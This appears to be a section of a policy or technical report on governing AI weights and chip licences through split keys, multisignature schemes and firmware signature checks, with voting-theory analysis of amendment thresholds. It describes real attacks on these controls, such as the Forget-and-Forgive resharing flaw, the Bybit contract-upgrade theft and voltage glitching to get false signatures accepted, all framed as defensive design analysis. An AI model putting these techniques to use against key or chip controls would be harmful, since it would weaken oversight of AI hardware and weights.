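The main protocol in *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Reconfiguration and Its Applications*, by Feng, Gao and colleagues, gives the incoming committee a new key, though an extension keeps the old one. In the main protocol, members distribute packages of shares that anyone can check, and the old committee's key supplies a random draw that selects about 30 of them. The new key is secure if at least one of the selected packages came from an honest member, so the rest need not be checked. On 256 servers in 16 cities, this took about one minute, compared with 104 seconds for an earlier method. The savings come from checking only a sample of the packages, so a committee of five or ten would gain nothing.

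### Flaws in deployed code

Resharing has failed in practice at the point when holders switch from old shares to new ones. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes a flaw in cryptocurrency wallet software that it calls "Forget-and-Forgive". The pair had presented it earlier as an attack on production code, in *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures* (2020). A holder who received only valid numbers overwrote the old share with the new one, but a holder who received an invalid number stopped and kept the old share. One dishonest member could therefore send valid numbers to some holders and invalid numbers to others, leaving them with old and new shares that could not be used together. Unless someone had a backup, the money would be lost, or the attacker could demand a ransom.

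The developers added a final round in which each member of the new committee had to confirm success to everyone, and nobody saved a new share until all the confirmations had arrived. This let any new member block the transfer, and it still did not fully solve the problem.

Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) examines software by the Dutch bank ING that included this repair. It describes a case in which four holders, A, B, C and D, with a threshold of three, admit a fifth, E. At the end of the transfer, E confirms success to A and B but reports failure to C and D. A and B then discard their old shares, while C and D discard their new ones. Neither pair can now reach the threshold on its own, but E has a new share and can complete a quorum with A and B. E, who had no power before the transfer, can therefore refuse to take part until the other four meet its demands.

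ING had implemented the repair correctly. The fault was the assumption that everybody receives the same message from E, which is not true when members write to each other directly. Kudelski Security concludes that developers have to guard against this in the surrounding application. A public record, like the ledger that Kondi and colleagues use for refreshes, would prevent this if all the members checked it before erasing anything. Rival governments holding keys would need to agree on who runs that record.

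*Multiple Bugs in Multi-Party Computation* (Shlomovits and Aumasson, 2020) also describes a flaw in code that refreshed a key shared between two parties. To save time, the developers had replaced a slow proof with a faster one that no longer tied the new share to the old. The same link is missing when the dealer splits 12 instead of 11. An attacker could alternate refreshes with attempts to sign, learn a little from each success or failure, and eventually steal the funds.

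### Resharing compared with making a new key

Instead of resharing the old key, the new committee can generate its own, which makes the old shares useless for anything protected by the new key. Generating a key is quick, according to measurements by Feng and colleagues, and most of the work is in updating everything that depends on the old one.

| | Resharing the same key | Making a new key |
|---|---|---|
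| Encrypted weights | Stay as they are | A machine must decrypt them and encrypt them again |
| Chips and other verifiers | Stay as they are | Each must accept the new public key |
| Anyone who has the old key or a quorum of old shares | Can still decrypt and sign | Can still decrypt old copies, but cannot sign once verifiers reject the old key |

If the weights are encrypted, a quorum of the old keyholders has to approve one last decryption, which briefly exposes the weights. Developers can reduce the work by encrypting the weights with a separate file key and using the committee's key to encrypt only the file key. Replacing the committee's key then means re-encrypting just the file key, which is a few dozen bytes. But anyone who already has the file key can keep using it.

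When a signing key is replaced, every verifier needs the new one. Cimatti and colleagues give the example of a private blockchain, where computers that missed the update would reject valid blocks. Chips that missed an update would reject licences signed with the new key. If those chips stop working without a valid licence, a change of committee could accidentally shut down a data centre. The old committee could sign a certificate authenticating the new key, but Schultz objects that a verifier out of contact for years would need the whole chain of certificates, one for each change of membership.

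Resharing is therefore the better choice for routine changes, when the holders trust one another to erase their old shares and nobody suspects a theft. A new key is the only safe choice if someone may have gathered a quorum of shares from one period, or if the software leaked the key. In December 2021, Tymokhanov and Shlomovits published an attack that extracted whole keys from wallets that used two popular methods of joint signing. Ledger's *Alpha-Rays* (2021) advised owners of vulnerable wallets to create new ones. Ledger sells a competing kind of wallet, but the advice was sound, because resharing would only have produced new shares of a stolen key.

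A new key is also the safer choice when a committee raises its threshold or expels members it no longer trusts, because the change then doesn't depend on the old holders erasing their shares. This works well for signing keys, since a chip that has dropped the old public key will ignore any signature made with old shares. It works less well for weights, since a quorum of old shares can still decrypt any copy of the file encrypted under the old key.

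Even for signing keys, somebody has to tell the chips which key to accept next. If the old key alone can authorize its replacement, a thief who stole it can authorize one too, and the chips will follow whichever instruction arrives first.

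## Systems that can enforce a separate amendment rule

With secret sharing alone, the amendment threshold K always equals the use threshold k. As in the toy scheme, any group that can recover the key can also deal new shares of it, whatever the charter requires.

A separate key for amendments works only if an enforcement layer requires a signature from it before accepting a change. Suppose three of five holders can use a key, but the charter requires four for an amendment. The designers could create a second key for amendments and split it so that four holders must combine their shares. But three holders who can recover the first key can still deal new shares of it without the second.

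### Keys that nobody assembles

The argument depends on the holders being able to assemble the key. With threshold signing, they normally combine only partial results and never assemble the key. But the shares are still numbers on the holders' own computers, so three holders can still choose to ignore the signing program and combine their shares directly, or to run the resharing protocol with outsiders.

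Hardware can enforce a higher threshold for resharing a key than for using it. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on command without releasing it. Each of the five holders could have a module containing one share. The module would help to sign a licence whenever its holder asked, but would take part in resharing only after checking signatures from four of the five. Three holders could then use the key but not copy it, so they could not keep using it after giving up their modules. They could still sign whatever an outsider wanted or hand over the modules.

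Many commercial hardware security modules can require one quorum of smart cards for using a key and another for administering the device. Administration often includes restoring a backup of the key to a second module, so the administrators' quorum can copy the key. The vendor also has power because it signs the firmware, the built-in program that checks for a quorum.

A module's casing usually protects its owner from thieves, but here it must also resist the owner, which may be a state with a laboratory and years to work on it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although someone broke an older device by IBM, which makes some of the four. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how well the four would withstand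 an attack by a state.

### One-time and recurring acts

Even a perfect module could not protect a model's weights after a quorum had approved their release. The weights have to leave the module to run on AI chips, and anyone who copies them at that point needs no further approval to use them. For other acts, the keyholders must give a new approval each time, and it has to satisfy the current rules.

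| Approved act | What the quorum keeps after losing its authority |
|---|---|
| Decrypting the weights into an ordinary file | The weights, permanently |
| Running the weights inside a secure enclave | The outputs, and the weights too if someone breaks the enclave |
| Licensing chips for three months | Use of the chips until the licence expires, and any model they have trained by then |
| Signing new rules for chips | The new rules, until the chips load a replacement |

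A stricter amendment rule is most useful when someone has stolen keys that authorise recurring acts. Suppose a thief copies three of the five signing keys in a multisignature with k = 3 and K = 4. The thief can issue chip licences but can't change the list of keyholders. The real holders still have all five keys, so four of them can replace the stolen ones, and the thief's power ends when the last licence the thief issued expires. If K were also 3, the thief could expel the real holders first. If the same keys decrypted weights, the thief would need to use them only once, and replacing them afterwards wouldn't help.

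The rule protects less against disloyal holders. If three conspire, the other two are too few to expel them. The three can't expel the other two either, but they can keep issuing licences.

Designers can make decryption a recurring step by letting the weights run only inside an enclave that requires new approval at regular intervals, such as every week. The protection then depends on the enclave's security. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in such enclaves that an attacker can exploit without touching the hardware, and that Nvidia doesn't claim its version can resist sophisticated physical tampering.

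### Multisignature contracts

A multisignature contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when enough owners have signed. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run the program, so an owner can't skip the signature check by altering the copy on one machine. Its programmers can require three signatures to make a payment and four to change the owners.

Safe, a widely used contract of this kind, has a single threshold. Only the wallet itself can call the functions that add an owner, remove one or change the threshold, so owners approve these changes with the same number of signatures as a payment. Owners who want a stricter rule must attach extra code that inspects each transaction before it runs, and that code must also prevent owners from removing it with only the ordinary number of signatures.

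The code that checks signatures can also be replaced. According to the blockchain security firm BlockSec, each Safe wallet stores its threshold and the address of a second contract, which contains all the working code, including the signature check. A single approved transaction can overwrite that address and so replace the check.

Thieves used this route against the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, put the loss at more than $1.4 billion and describe it as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* traces the attack to the compromised machine of a developer at Safe, Bybit's supplier. Bybit's signers saw a legitimate transaction on Safe's web page, but their signing devices received a different one. Three of them signed it, which met the wallet's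 threshold.

The transaction overwrote the stored address, and the wallet began running the attackers' code, which included functions for emptying the wallet. The attackers had replaced the code that counted signatures, so they didn't have to steal the signers' keys or lower the threshold.

A separate amendment rule would not necessarily have prevented the theft. CertiK notes that the data looked to the signers like a simple call to a "transfer" function, not an "upgrade". If the wallet had required four signatures only for calls to its own functions that change owners or the threshold, this transaction would still have gone through with three. An amendment rule has to cover every transaction that could alter the checker, whatever its label. In Safe's design, that includes any transaction that lets outside code write to the wallet's storage.

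Requiring more signers might not have helped either. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that all of Bybit's signers used the compromised web page, so a fourth signer would have seen the same false transaction. Keyholders are independent only if they have separate ways of seeing what they are signing as well as separate keys.

### The Update Framework

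The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates securely, uses different keys for ordinary acts and amendments. Holders of "targets" keys approve the software. Holders of "root" keys sign a file that lists the keys and thresholds for every role, including root. Each device ships with a trusted copy of this file. A project could require two of five targets keys to release software but three of five root keys to change who may release it. Under the specification, root keys should stay offline.

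Replacing the root keys requires signatures from both the old and the new holders. A device that trusts version 1 of the root file accepts version 2 only if enough of the keys listed in each version have signed it. In the specification's example, version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, so version 2 needs at least two signatures from the old list and three from the new one. A signature from a key on both lists can count toward both thresholds.

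The old holders' signatures authorise the change. The new holders' signatures show that they have working keys, so a clerical error can't transfer control to keys that nobody has. These new signatures don't protect against a hostile old quorum, because the old quorum writes the new list. A thief with two keys from version 1 could publish a version 2 that lists only the thief's own key, set the threshold to one, and sign with all three keys. If a root quorum is compromised, the specification advises replacing the keys through some other channel and warns that safe recovery is "nearly impossible".

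Once a device has accepted version 2, it no longer accepts signatures from the version 1 keys, even if nobody erases them. A device that has been offline for years downloads every intermediate root file and checks them in order. Schultz objected to such long chains of certificates, but the specification allows them and suggests a limit of about a thousand files per update. Retired keys are still dangerous to devices that have not updated, because a device on version 1 would accept a false version 2 from anyone with two of the old keys.

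Whoever runs the distribution server can also delay an amendment by withholding the new root file, even without any root keys. The delay is limited because each root file expires, after which devices stop updating and report a possible attack.

*Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed extension to the framework, would let a role change its own keys and threshold using only signatures from its old keys. An online key that signs automatically could then sign its own replacement without approval from the holders of the offline key above it. This would save those holders work, but the role's amendment threshold would again equal its use threshold.

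If the targets keys can approve a new version of the program that checks signatures, two targets signers can install a version that ignores the root file and so bypass the root threshold of three. The system must therefore prevent ordinary approvals from replacing that program.

### Chip firmware

The same problem arises with the tamper-proof processor that Petrie and colleagues propose putting beside each AI chip. Petrie and Aarne give a short program, Algorithm 1, by which the processor would decide whether to accept new firmware. Its inputs are the firmware, the signatures that came with it, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. The program has four steps:

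1. It computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It goes through the signatures, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list and any from a signer it has already counted.
3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key.
4. It accepts the firmware as soon as it has counted k valid signatures, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

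As written, Algorithm 1 has no separate amendment rule, because it counts signatures without checking what the update would do. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the list of signers or the approval logic. With k = 3, three of five signers could install firmware that recognises only one signer and sets k to 1.

Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a separate amendment rule. Updates to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a parameter file as long as the values stayed within a specified range. The file might set the largest training run that the chips allow. This division should be more robust than a rule based on a function's name, because a parameter file contains only values. If the processor reads the file correctly and rejects out-of-range values, changing the file cannot alter the list of signers.

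The processor must also refuse old updates. Suppose signers A, B and C once approved firmware that listed E as a signer, and the group has since expelled E. A, B and C are still on the list, so their signatures on the old file are still valid, and anyone who kept the file could reinstall it and restore E as a signer. Algorithm 1 doesn't check for this. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual defence, rollback protection, which makes a device reject any version numbered below a minimum stored in its secure memory.

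An amendment also has no effect until the chips install it, and an operator might choose not to install it. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each licence name the oldest firmware version allowed. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore an amendment for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for operators. If a chip measured the licence period by counting processor cycles instead of using a clock, its owner could leave it idle and use the remaining time later.

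On existing hardware, the manufacturer can overrule all the signers. Devices with Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. If the k-of-n check were part of that firmware, the manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key, could replace the check with one that accepted a single signature. Real joint control would require the manufacturer to give up this power or become one of several signers. Someone with physical access can sometimes get a false signature accepted by disturbing the chip's voltage at the instant it checks the signature.

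### Governments with authority over the operator

A government can bypass an enforcement layer by giving orders to the company that runs the machines. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would comply by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

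The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the technique narrow and its results minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal authority plausible. The Commerce Department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking.

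The Commerce Department could stop two models worldwide with this order, and few people had to agree to it. S&P Global reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter went through no interagency review and that a senior official told Congress none was required. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not made the order public.

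Splitting keys among several countries would not have prevented this. Joint control divides the power to approve an action, but here the government was stopping one. If all the machines are in one country, its government can order the operator to switch them off, no matter where the keyholders live. Joint control offers more protection when a government wants to force a change, such as new chip firmware, because ordering one keyholder to sign produces only one signature. But if the manufacturer's key can override the keyholders, an order to the manufacturer would be enough.

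An export order might also exclude keyholders without a vote. Rozenshtein points out that controls on model weights would apply to Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. If taking part in decryption gave foreign keyholders access to the weights, similar controls could make it unlawful for them to take part, though they would remain members under the charter.

The order may have influenced other companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI's compliance was formally voluntary. In October, the same author, Conner (2026), wrote in *The Many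 Open Questions* that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, leaving unclear which models were covered. Anyone designing a joint scheme in the United States would have to allow for an unpublished government rule that takes precedence over their own.

### Protecting the checker, and the cost when it has a bug

One remedy is to divide the enforcement layer among several vendors. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and comparing the results. With three processors, two could outvote the third, so a dishonest manufacturer would need an accomplice. Requiring all three to agree would also prevent any one from cheating alone, but one faulty or hostile processor could then stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk of sabotage. Using several vendors doesn't protect against a bug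 in the instructions, since all three processors would run it, and it gives little protection against a government if the vendors are all in its territory.

Keyholders can check a device for hidden powers before relying on it if its design is public. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They estimate that designing such a processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, which is modest for a group of states. An inspection could reveal that the manufacturer's key overrules everyone else's, but it can't stop the manufacturer from using that key. Publishing the design helps both attackers and defenders find bugs, so the keyholders need a quick way to install repairs.

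The most drastic remedy is to remove the upgrade path, so that nobody can replace the checker. If Bybit's wallet had made its code address permanent, the attackers could not have swapped the code with one transaction, though they might still have tricked the signers into sending money away. If a permanent contract has a bug, its owners can move their money to a new contract before a thief takes it, but the owners of AI chips would have to replace the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a change built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. A flaw in a permanent check could last about as long. The same would apply if a quantum computer broke the signature method, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

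Keyholders can also lose an upgrade path by accident. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the device-software company Foundries.io for its version of The Update Framework, warns that customers who lose their file of root keys can never change their update keys again. Once the root file expires, they can't send updates to their devices.

A compromise is to make only a small part permanent, such as the code that counts signatures and protects the list of signers. A smaller part is easier to test thoroughly or prove correct, although a proof about the code would not rule out voltage attacks on the chip that runs it. The permanent part would have to cover every way an update could change the signers. Otherwise, a quorum could use the rest of the firmware to bypass it.

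Petrie and Aarne discuss a related option for chip owners who fear that the signers will later impose harsher rules. Each chip could include a fallback version of its rules that partly throttles performance but that no later update can revoke. Owners could then keep some use of their chips whatever the signers decided. But if someone found a security flaw in the fallback version, the signers could not patch it without the cooperation of the chips' users, who may be the companies or states that the rules exist to restrain.

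## How many votes it should take to change the threshold

An enforcement layer can require a separate number of votes, K, to amend the rules, but the keyholders still have to choose K. If K is lower than k, the threshold for ordinary acts, it becomes the effective threshold for those acts too, because a group that can amend the rules can first lower k. For example, with seven keyholders, k = 5 and K = 4, any four can lower k to four and then decrypt a model.

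This takes away the other three keyholders' veto. The four could even set the use threshold to one, which would let any keyholder use the system alone.

Setting K to five or more prevents this, as long as K also applies to changes in K. If a charter required six votes to change the use threshold but only four to change that requirement, four keyholders could first cut the six to four and then change the use threshold themselves. The effective threshold is therefore the lowest number of votes required at any level of these rules.

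### California's two-thirds rule

In 2000, California law required two-thirds of those voting to approve school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a statewide ballot proposition. Proposition 39 cut it to 55% that year and passed with 53.4% of the vote, which was below even the new threshold. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) calls this combination of rules "inherently unstable".

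An unstable rule can still last if most voters like it. In 2024, a California proposition would have cut the two-thirds vote required for local housing and infrastructure bonds to 55%, but only 44.99% voted in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *California Lower Supermajority Requirement to 55% for Local Special Taxes*.

A simple majority can also raise a threshold and so bind later majorities. Proposition 43, on the November 2026 ballot, would have raised the threshold for local special taxes proposed by citizen petition from a simple majority to two-thirds. The proposition itself needed only a simple majority, but voters rejected it (Yu, 2026, *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*). A separate measure, ACA 13, would have required any initiative that raised a voting threshold to pass by that same higher threshold. It came off the ballot in June in a deal between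 state leaders and the backers of a stricter tax measure (BWS Law, 2026, *Public Law Update*).

Keyholders could adopt the principle behind ACA 13. Without it, if K = 4, four of seven keyholders could raise K to seven, and reversing that would take all seven. ACA 13 covered only increases, but keyholders need protection against decreases too. Requiring a threshold amendment to get at least as many votes as the larger of the old and new thresholds would cover both. The Update Framework similarly requires a new root file to meet both the old and new thresholds for root keys. A 2003 draft constitution for the European Union would have let national leaders replace unanimous voting with a qualified majority in some areas, but only by a unanimous decision.

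California's threshold has also fallen without a vote to lower it. In 1996, voters approved a two-thirds requirement for special taxes, and for decades most people assumed that it covered all such taxes. In 2017, the state Supreme Court ruled that it applied only to taxes that local officials put on the ballot. Yu notes that several taxes proposed by citizens have since passed with a simple majority, including a large Los Angeles tax on mansion sales. Keyholders who let a court or committee interpret their charter also give that body some of the power to amend it.

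### A model of voting on voting rules

Barbera and Jackson (2004) ask which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. In their model, a constitution is a pair of numbers corresponding to k and K. They describe the US Senate as passing bills by simple majority but needing 67 of 100 votes to change its rules.

Each voter i knows only the probability, pᵢ, of favouring a future proposal. Voters make up their minds independently, and each scores 1 if the outcome is the one they want and 0 if it isn't. A voter's expected score under threshold k is:

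Uᵢ(k) = pᵢ × P(at least k − 1 of the others are in favour) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most k − 1 of the others are in favour)

The first term is the chance that the voter wants the proposal and it passes, counting the voter's own vote. The second is the chance that the voter opposes it and it fails. The pair (k, K) is self-stable if no other use threshold would give K or more voters a higher score than k does.

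The model depends on voters being uncertain about what they will want. If they already know, and changing the threshold takes as many votes as using the system, a vote on the threshold can't change the outcome. Suppose there are seven keyholders and both thresholds are five. If five favour an act, it passes, and the two opponents are too few to raise the threshold first. If only four favour it, they would like to lower the threshold but need a fifth vote, and the other three prefer to keep the threshold where it is.

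Barbera and Jackson give this argument for any threshold, but it works only if the threshold is more than half of the group. In a 3-of-7 scheme with K also at three, three keyholders could decrypt a model, but the other four could block them by first voting to raise the threshold to four. The argument also fails when K is below k, as in the opening example, but it still works when K is above k. Keyholders can therefore prevent last-minute changes of threshold by setting k to more than half of the group and K to at least k.

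### A group with no stable single threshold

Before voters know which proposals they will face, using one threshold for everything can lead to endless changes. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters, three of whom have a 50% chance of favouring any proposal. The fourth has a 37.5% chance and the fifth 18.75%. Their formula gives the voters these chances of getting the outcome they want:

| Threshold | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
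|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% |

If the threshold starts at five, all five voters prefer four. At four, voters 1 to 4 prefer three and have enough votes to get it. At three, voters 1, 2 and 3 can lower it to two. But at two, voters 4 and 5 prefer three and have enough votes to raise it again, so the threshold alternates between two and three forever.

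Requiring four votes for amendments ends the cycle, because only three voters want to lower the threshold from three and only one wants to raise it. Banning thresholds below a majority also ends it. Barbera and Jackson prove that some single threshold is then always stable.

A weakness of the model is that it includes neither the effort of changing a rule nor bargaining between voters. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each gain only 0.2 percentage points by moving from three to two, while voter 4 loses 11 points and voter 5 loses 25. Real keyholders would be unlikely to call a vote for so small a gain, and voters 4 and 5 would have good reason to offer the others something to leave the rule alone.

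### Pairs of thresholds that survive

If all voters are equally likely to favour a proposal, each of them does best under simple majority rule. This is true even if each opposes 99 proposals in 100 and so might be expected to prefer a high threshold. When a group of similar people splits five to two, each member is more likely to be among the five, and so wants the larger side to win. Seven such keyholders with a use threshold of five would vote unanimously to lower it to four, so they could make the change even if it required all seven votes (K = 7).

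Barbera and Jackson find that a simple majority for use and unanimity for amendments is always self-stable in groups whose members differ. At least one voter doesn't want to go above a majority and at least one doesn't want to go below it, so no change can win every vote. With an odd number of voters, the pair is also self-stable if amendments need one vote less than unanimity. For seven keyholders, this gives k = 4 votes for use and K = 6 or 7 for amendments. Every other fixed pair of thresholds fails to be self-stable in some group.

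A group can also set its threshold, k, at the median of its members' preferred thresholds. That k is stable as long as K, the number of votes needed to change it, is at least a majority. But a change of membership can move the median, and the old k may then no longer be stable under the same K.

The common combination of simple majority for use and two-thirds for amendments is less secure. Barbera and Jackson give an example with 16 voters, of whom 11 favour almost every proposal and five favour almost none. Simple majority rule requires nine votes, but the 11 would do best with a threshold of six, and they have just over two-thirds of the votes, which is enough to lower it. The combination is stable if at least a third of the voters don't want to lower the use threshold and at least a third don't want to raise it. The danger for AI keyholders is therefore a large bloc. If five of seven keyholders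 are close allies, K = 5 gives the other two no protection.

### How keyholders differ from the model's voters

The model treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Keyholders may disagree, because they can reconsider a refusal to release an AI system's weights but can't recall weights that have leaked. This is a good reason to set k above a majority, regardless of the model's result. Barbera and Jackson consider voters who care more about one kind of outcome than the other, and some of their results need extra conditions in that case.

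The assumption that keyholders vote independently is also unrealistic. Allied states would often vote together, as would keyholders who rely on the same intelligence agency or technical adviser. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge that their results may not hold if voters' preferences are correlated.

The model leaves out bribes and threats. Someone who already has three loyal keyholders out of seven must win over one more if K is four, two if K is five and three if K is six. Bribing a keyholder to support an amendment also buys more than bribing one to approve a single act, because the lower use threshold lasts. This is a reason to set K above k rather than equal to it.

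The model also assumes a fixed membership, although adding or expelling keyholders can change an outcome just as changing a threshold can. It further assumes that ordinary decisions and amendments stay separate. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, doubts this because ordinary decisions include budgets, appointments and emergency measures, which can make a separate amendment rule ineffective. If five keyholders control the budget by ordinary vote, they could stop paying for the enforcement layer that requires six votes for amendments.

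### Unequal votes and drift towards a dictator

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that give everyone an equal vote. Gafni also lets voters propose unequal ones and reaches a much bleaker result. In one central case, the same rule governs ordinary decisions and amendments, and each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. In that case, dictatorship is the only rule certain to survive among those under which extra support never hurts a proposal.

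A 3-of-5 scheme with keyholders A, B, C, D and E shows how the drift can start. A, B and C consider an amendment that would let C act with just A or just B, while any three keyholders could still act together. C gains. A gains when A and C want something that the others oppose, but loses equally often when B and C do. A is therefore indifferent overall, and so is B. If both vote yes anyway, the amendment passes by three votes to two, and C has more power than any other keyholder. Gafni proves that a step like this is possible from every rule except dictatorship.

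The proof assumes that indifferent voters are willing to support a change. If they stick with the existing rule, more rules survive. Gafni also found, in computations for groups of four and five, that additional rules survived when voters considered what a change might lead to next.

Requiring unanimity for amendments protects simple majority rule among an odd number of voters, whatever expectations they share, as long as indifferent voters vote to keep the existing rule. But it can't protect every threshold for using the system. Suppose seven keyholders form blocs of three, two and two, and every proposal has the support of exactly two blocs, with each pair equally likely. A 6-of-7 rule would defeat every proposal, so each keyholder would get the outcome they wanted only a third of the time. Under a 4-of-7 rule, every proposal would pass and each keyholder would get the outcome they wanted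 two-thirds of the time, so all seven would vote for the change.

In 2000, the economist Semih Koray proved another result about dictatorship, this one concerning how voters choose a voting rule. In the set-up described in Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, voters know their preferences among three or more options. They rank voting rules by the options those rules would choose, then use a rule to choose among rules. Koray proved that if a rule treats all options alike and respects unanimous preferences, it can always choose itself over any rivals only if it is a dictatorship.

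Koray and Slinko illustrate this with the Borda count, which awards points by rank. Two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With four points for first place and none for last, b wins with nine points to eight for a. If the first voter were dictator, a would win. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship to the Borda count, and the dictatorship wins when the voters use the Borda count to choose between the two rules.

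Banning inefficient rules, which can pick an option when everyone prefers another, barely helps. In the main case that Koray and Slinko study, the ban adds only an odd rule that picks the efficient option one particular voter likes least.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, the existing rule stays in place unless enough voters agree on a replacement. Keyholders amending a working scheme are in a similar position, so Koray's theorem doesn't mean that joint control must end in dictatorship. Koray's model is closer to a founding conference choosing among several draft charters. Gafni's result is the more relevant warning for keyholders, who could respond by requiring unanimity for any amendment that makes votes unequal.

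### What protects the amendment rule

Keyholders can protect the use rule with an amendment rule, and the amendment rule with a further rule, but the series has to stop somewhere. Usually, the amendment rule also governs changes to itself. In 1969, the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that this is logically impossible.

Suppose five of seven keyholders vote to raise K from five to six. Ross would set out the change as a deduction:

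1. An amendment is valid if five keyholders approve it.
2. Five keyholders have approved an amendment that raises the requirement to six.
3. Therefore, an amendment is valid only if six keyholders approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which can't happen in a valid argument from consistent premises. Ross wasn't satisfied by the answer that the old rule applies until the vote and the new one afterwards. Suber (1990) explains why in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*: even if the two rules are never in force together, the new one still takes its authority from a rule that it contradicts.

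Ross's solution was an unwritten higher rule that requires people to obey the current amending authority until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber objects that nobody could ever amend this higher rule.

Suber accepts that self-amendment may be contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. It has happened in 47 of the 50 US states, and lawyers don't find it controversial. Suber draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to argue that law ultimately depends on what citizens and officials accept, and they can accept a contradiction. If every valid rule needed an earlier and higher one, no legal system could have begun.

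Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle. Manish Oza argues that a legal system can produce legal reasons for replacing its own highest rule, even if it can't authorise the replacement. The argument relies on an analogy with logic. Alma Diamond, who reviewed Oza's then-recent article for the online law journal Jotwell in June 2026, isn't sure that the argument carries over to law.

A machine that counts signatures can change its own amendment rule without paradox. It stores K as a number, and when five valid signatures approve a change to six, it replaces the five with a six. Its program is in effect a written version of Ross's higher rule, because it always follows the number currently stored. But Ross's rule can't change, whereas someone may be able to replace the program. Joint control also lasts only as long as chip owners, manufacturers and governments keep using machines that run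 the program, so it depends on acceptance much as Suber says law does.

### Weakening a clause before changing it

If a clause protects other rules but not itself, keyholders can bypass it in two steps. Suppose five of seven keyholders can amend anything except the use threshold, which takes all seven to change. If five votes can also change that exception, five keyholders can delete it in one vote and lower the use threshold in the next. To prevent this, the charter must require seven votes to change the exception too.

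Having two separate ways to amend a charter can create the same weakness. Suber describes a "see-saw" method, in which people use each procedure to amend the other until they get the result they want. For example, a charter might let five keyholders amend its emergency procedure, and let a three-member emergency council amend the ordinary procedure. Neither body can change its own rules. But the council could cut the ordinary requirement from five votes to one, and a single friendly keyholder could then rewrite the emergency procedure as the council wished. Alternating in this way can produce any result if one procedure can temporarily give the other unlimited power, though Suber doesn't claim that it always can.

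Designers can look for such routes before adopting a charter. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for a blockchain whose users can amend their own voting rules, asks whether formal proofs could establish, for example, that some body can always propose amendments. It also asks whether repeated amendments eventually settle or keep cycling. Both questions are still open for Cardano's complicated system. But seven keyholders with one use threshold and one amendment threshold have only 49 possible pairs of values, so a computer could check every sequence of changes that any given group of them could make. The check becomes harder once a charter includes councils, exceptions and changing membership, which are also where two-step routes are most likely to appear.

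### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions contain a clause that forbids its own amendment. Suber argues that such clauses don't work in law, because later generations can decide their predecessors had no right to bind them, and courts typically approve the change.

A machine can enforce such a clause more strictly, and keyholders could create one by accident. If five of seven keyholders set K to eight, no later amendment could pass. Expelling two of the seven keyholders while K is six would have the same effect. The enforcement layer should therefore reject any amendment that would leave K larger than the number of keyholders. People could remove even a permanent rule in hardware by replacing the chips, but that could take years.

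### The cost of a high threshold

A high K protects bad rules as well as good ones. In an earlier draft, Barbera and Jackson mention the traditional argument that constitutions should be hard to amend because they contain accumulated wisdom that a short-sighted majority might throw away. This argument is weak for AI keyholders because their first charter would contain very little such wisdom. The founders would have to guess which uses are dangerous, which signature methods will last and which states will remain reliable.

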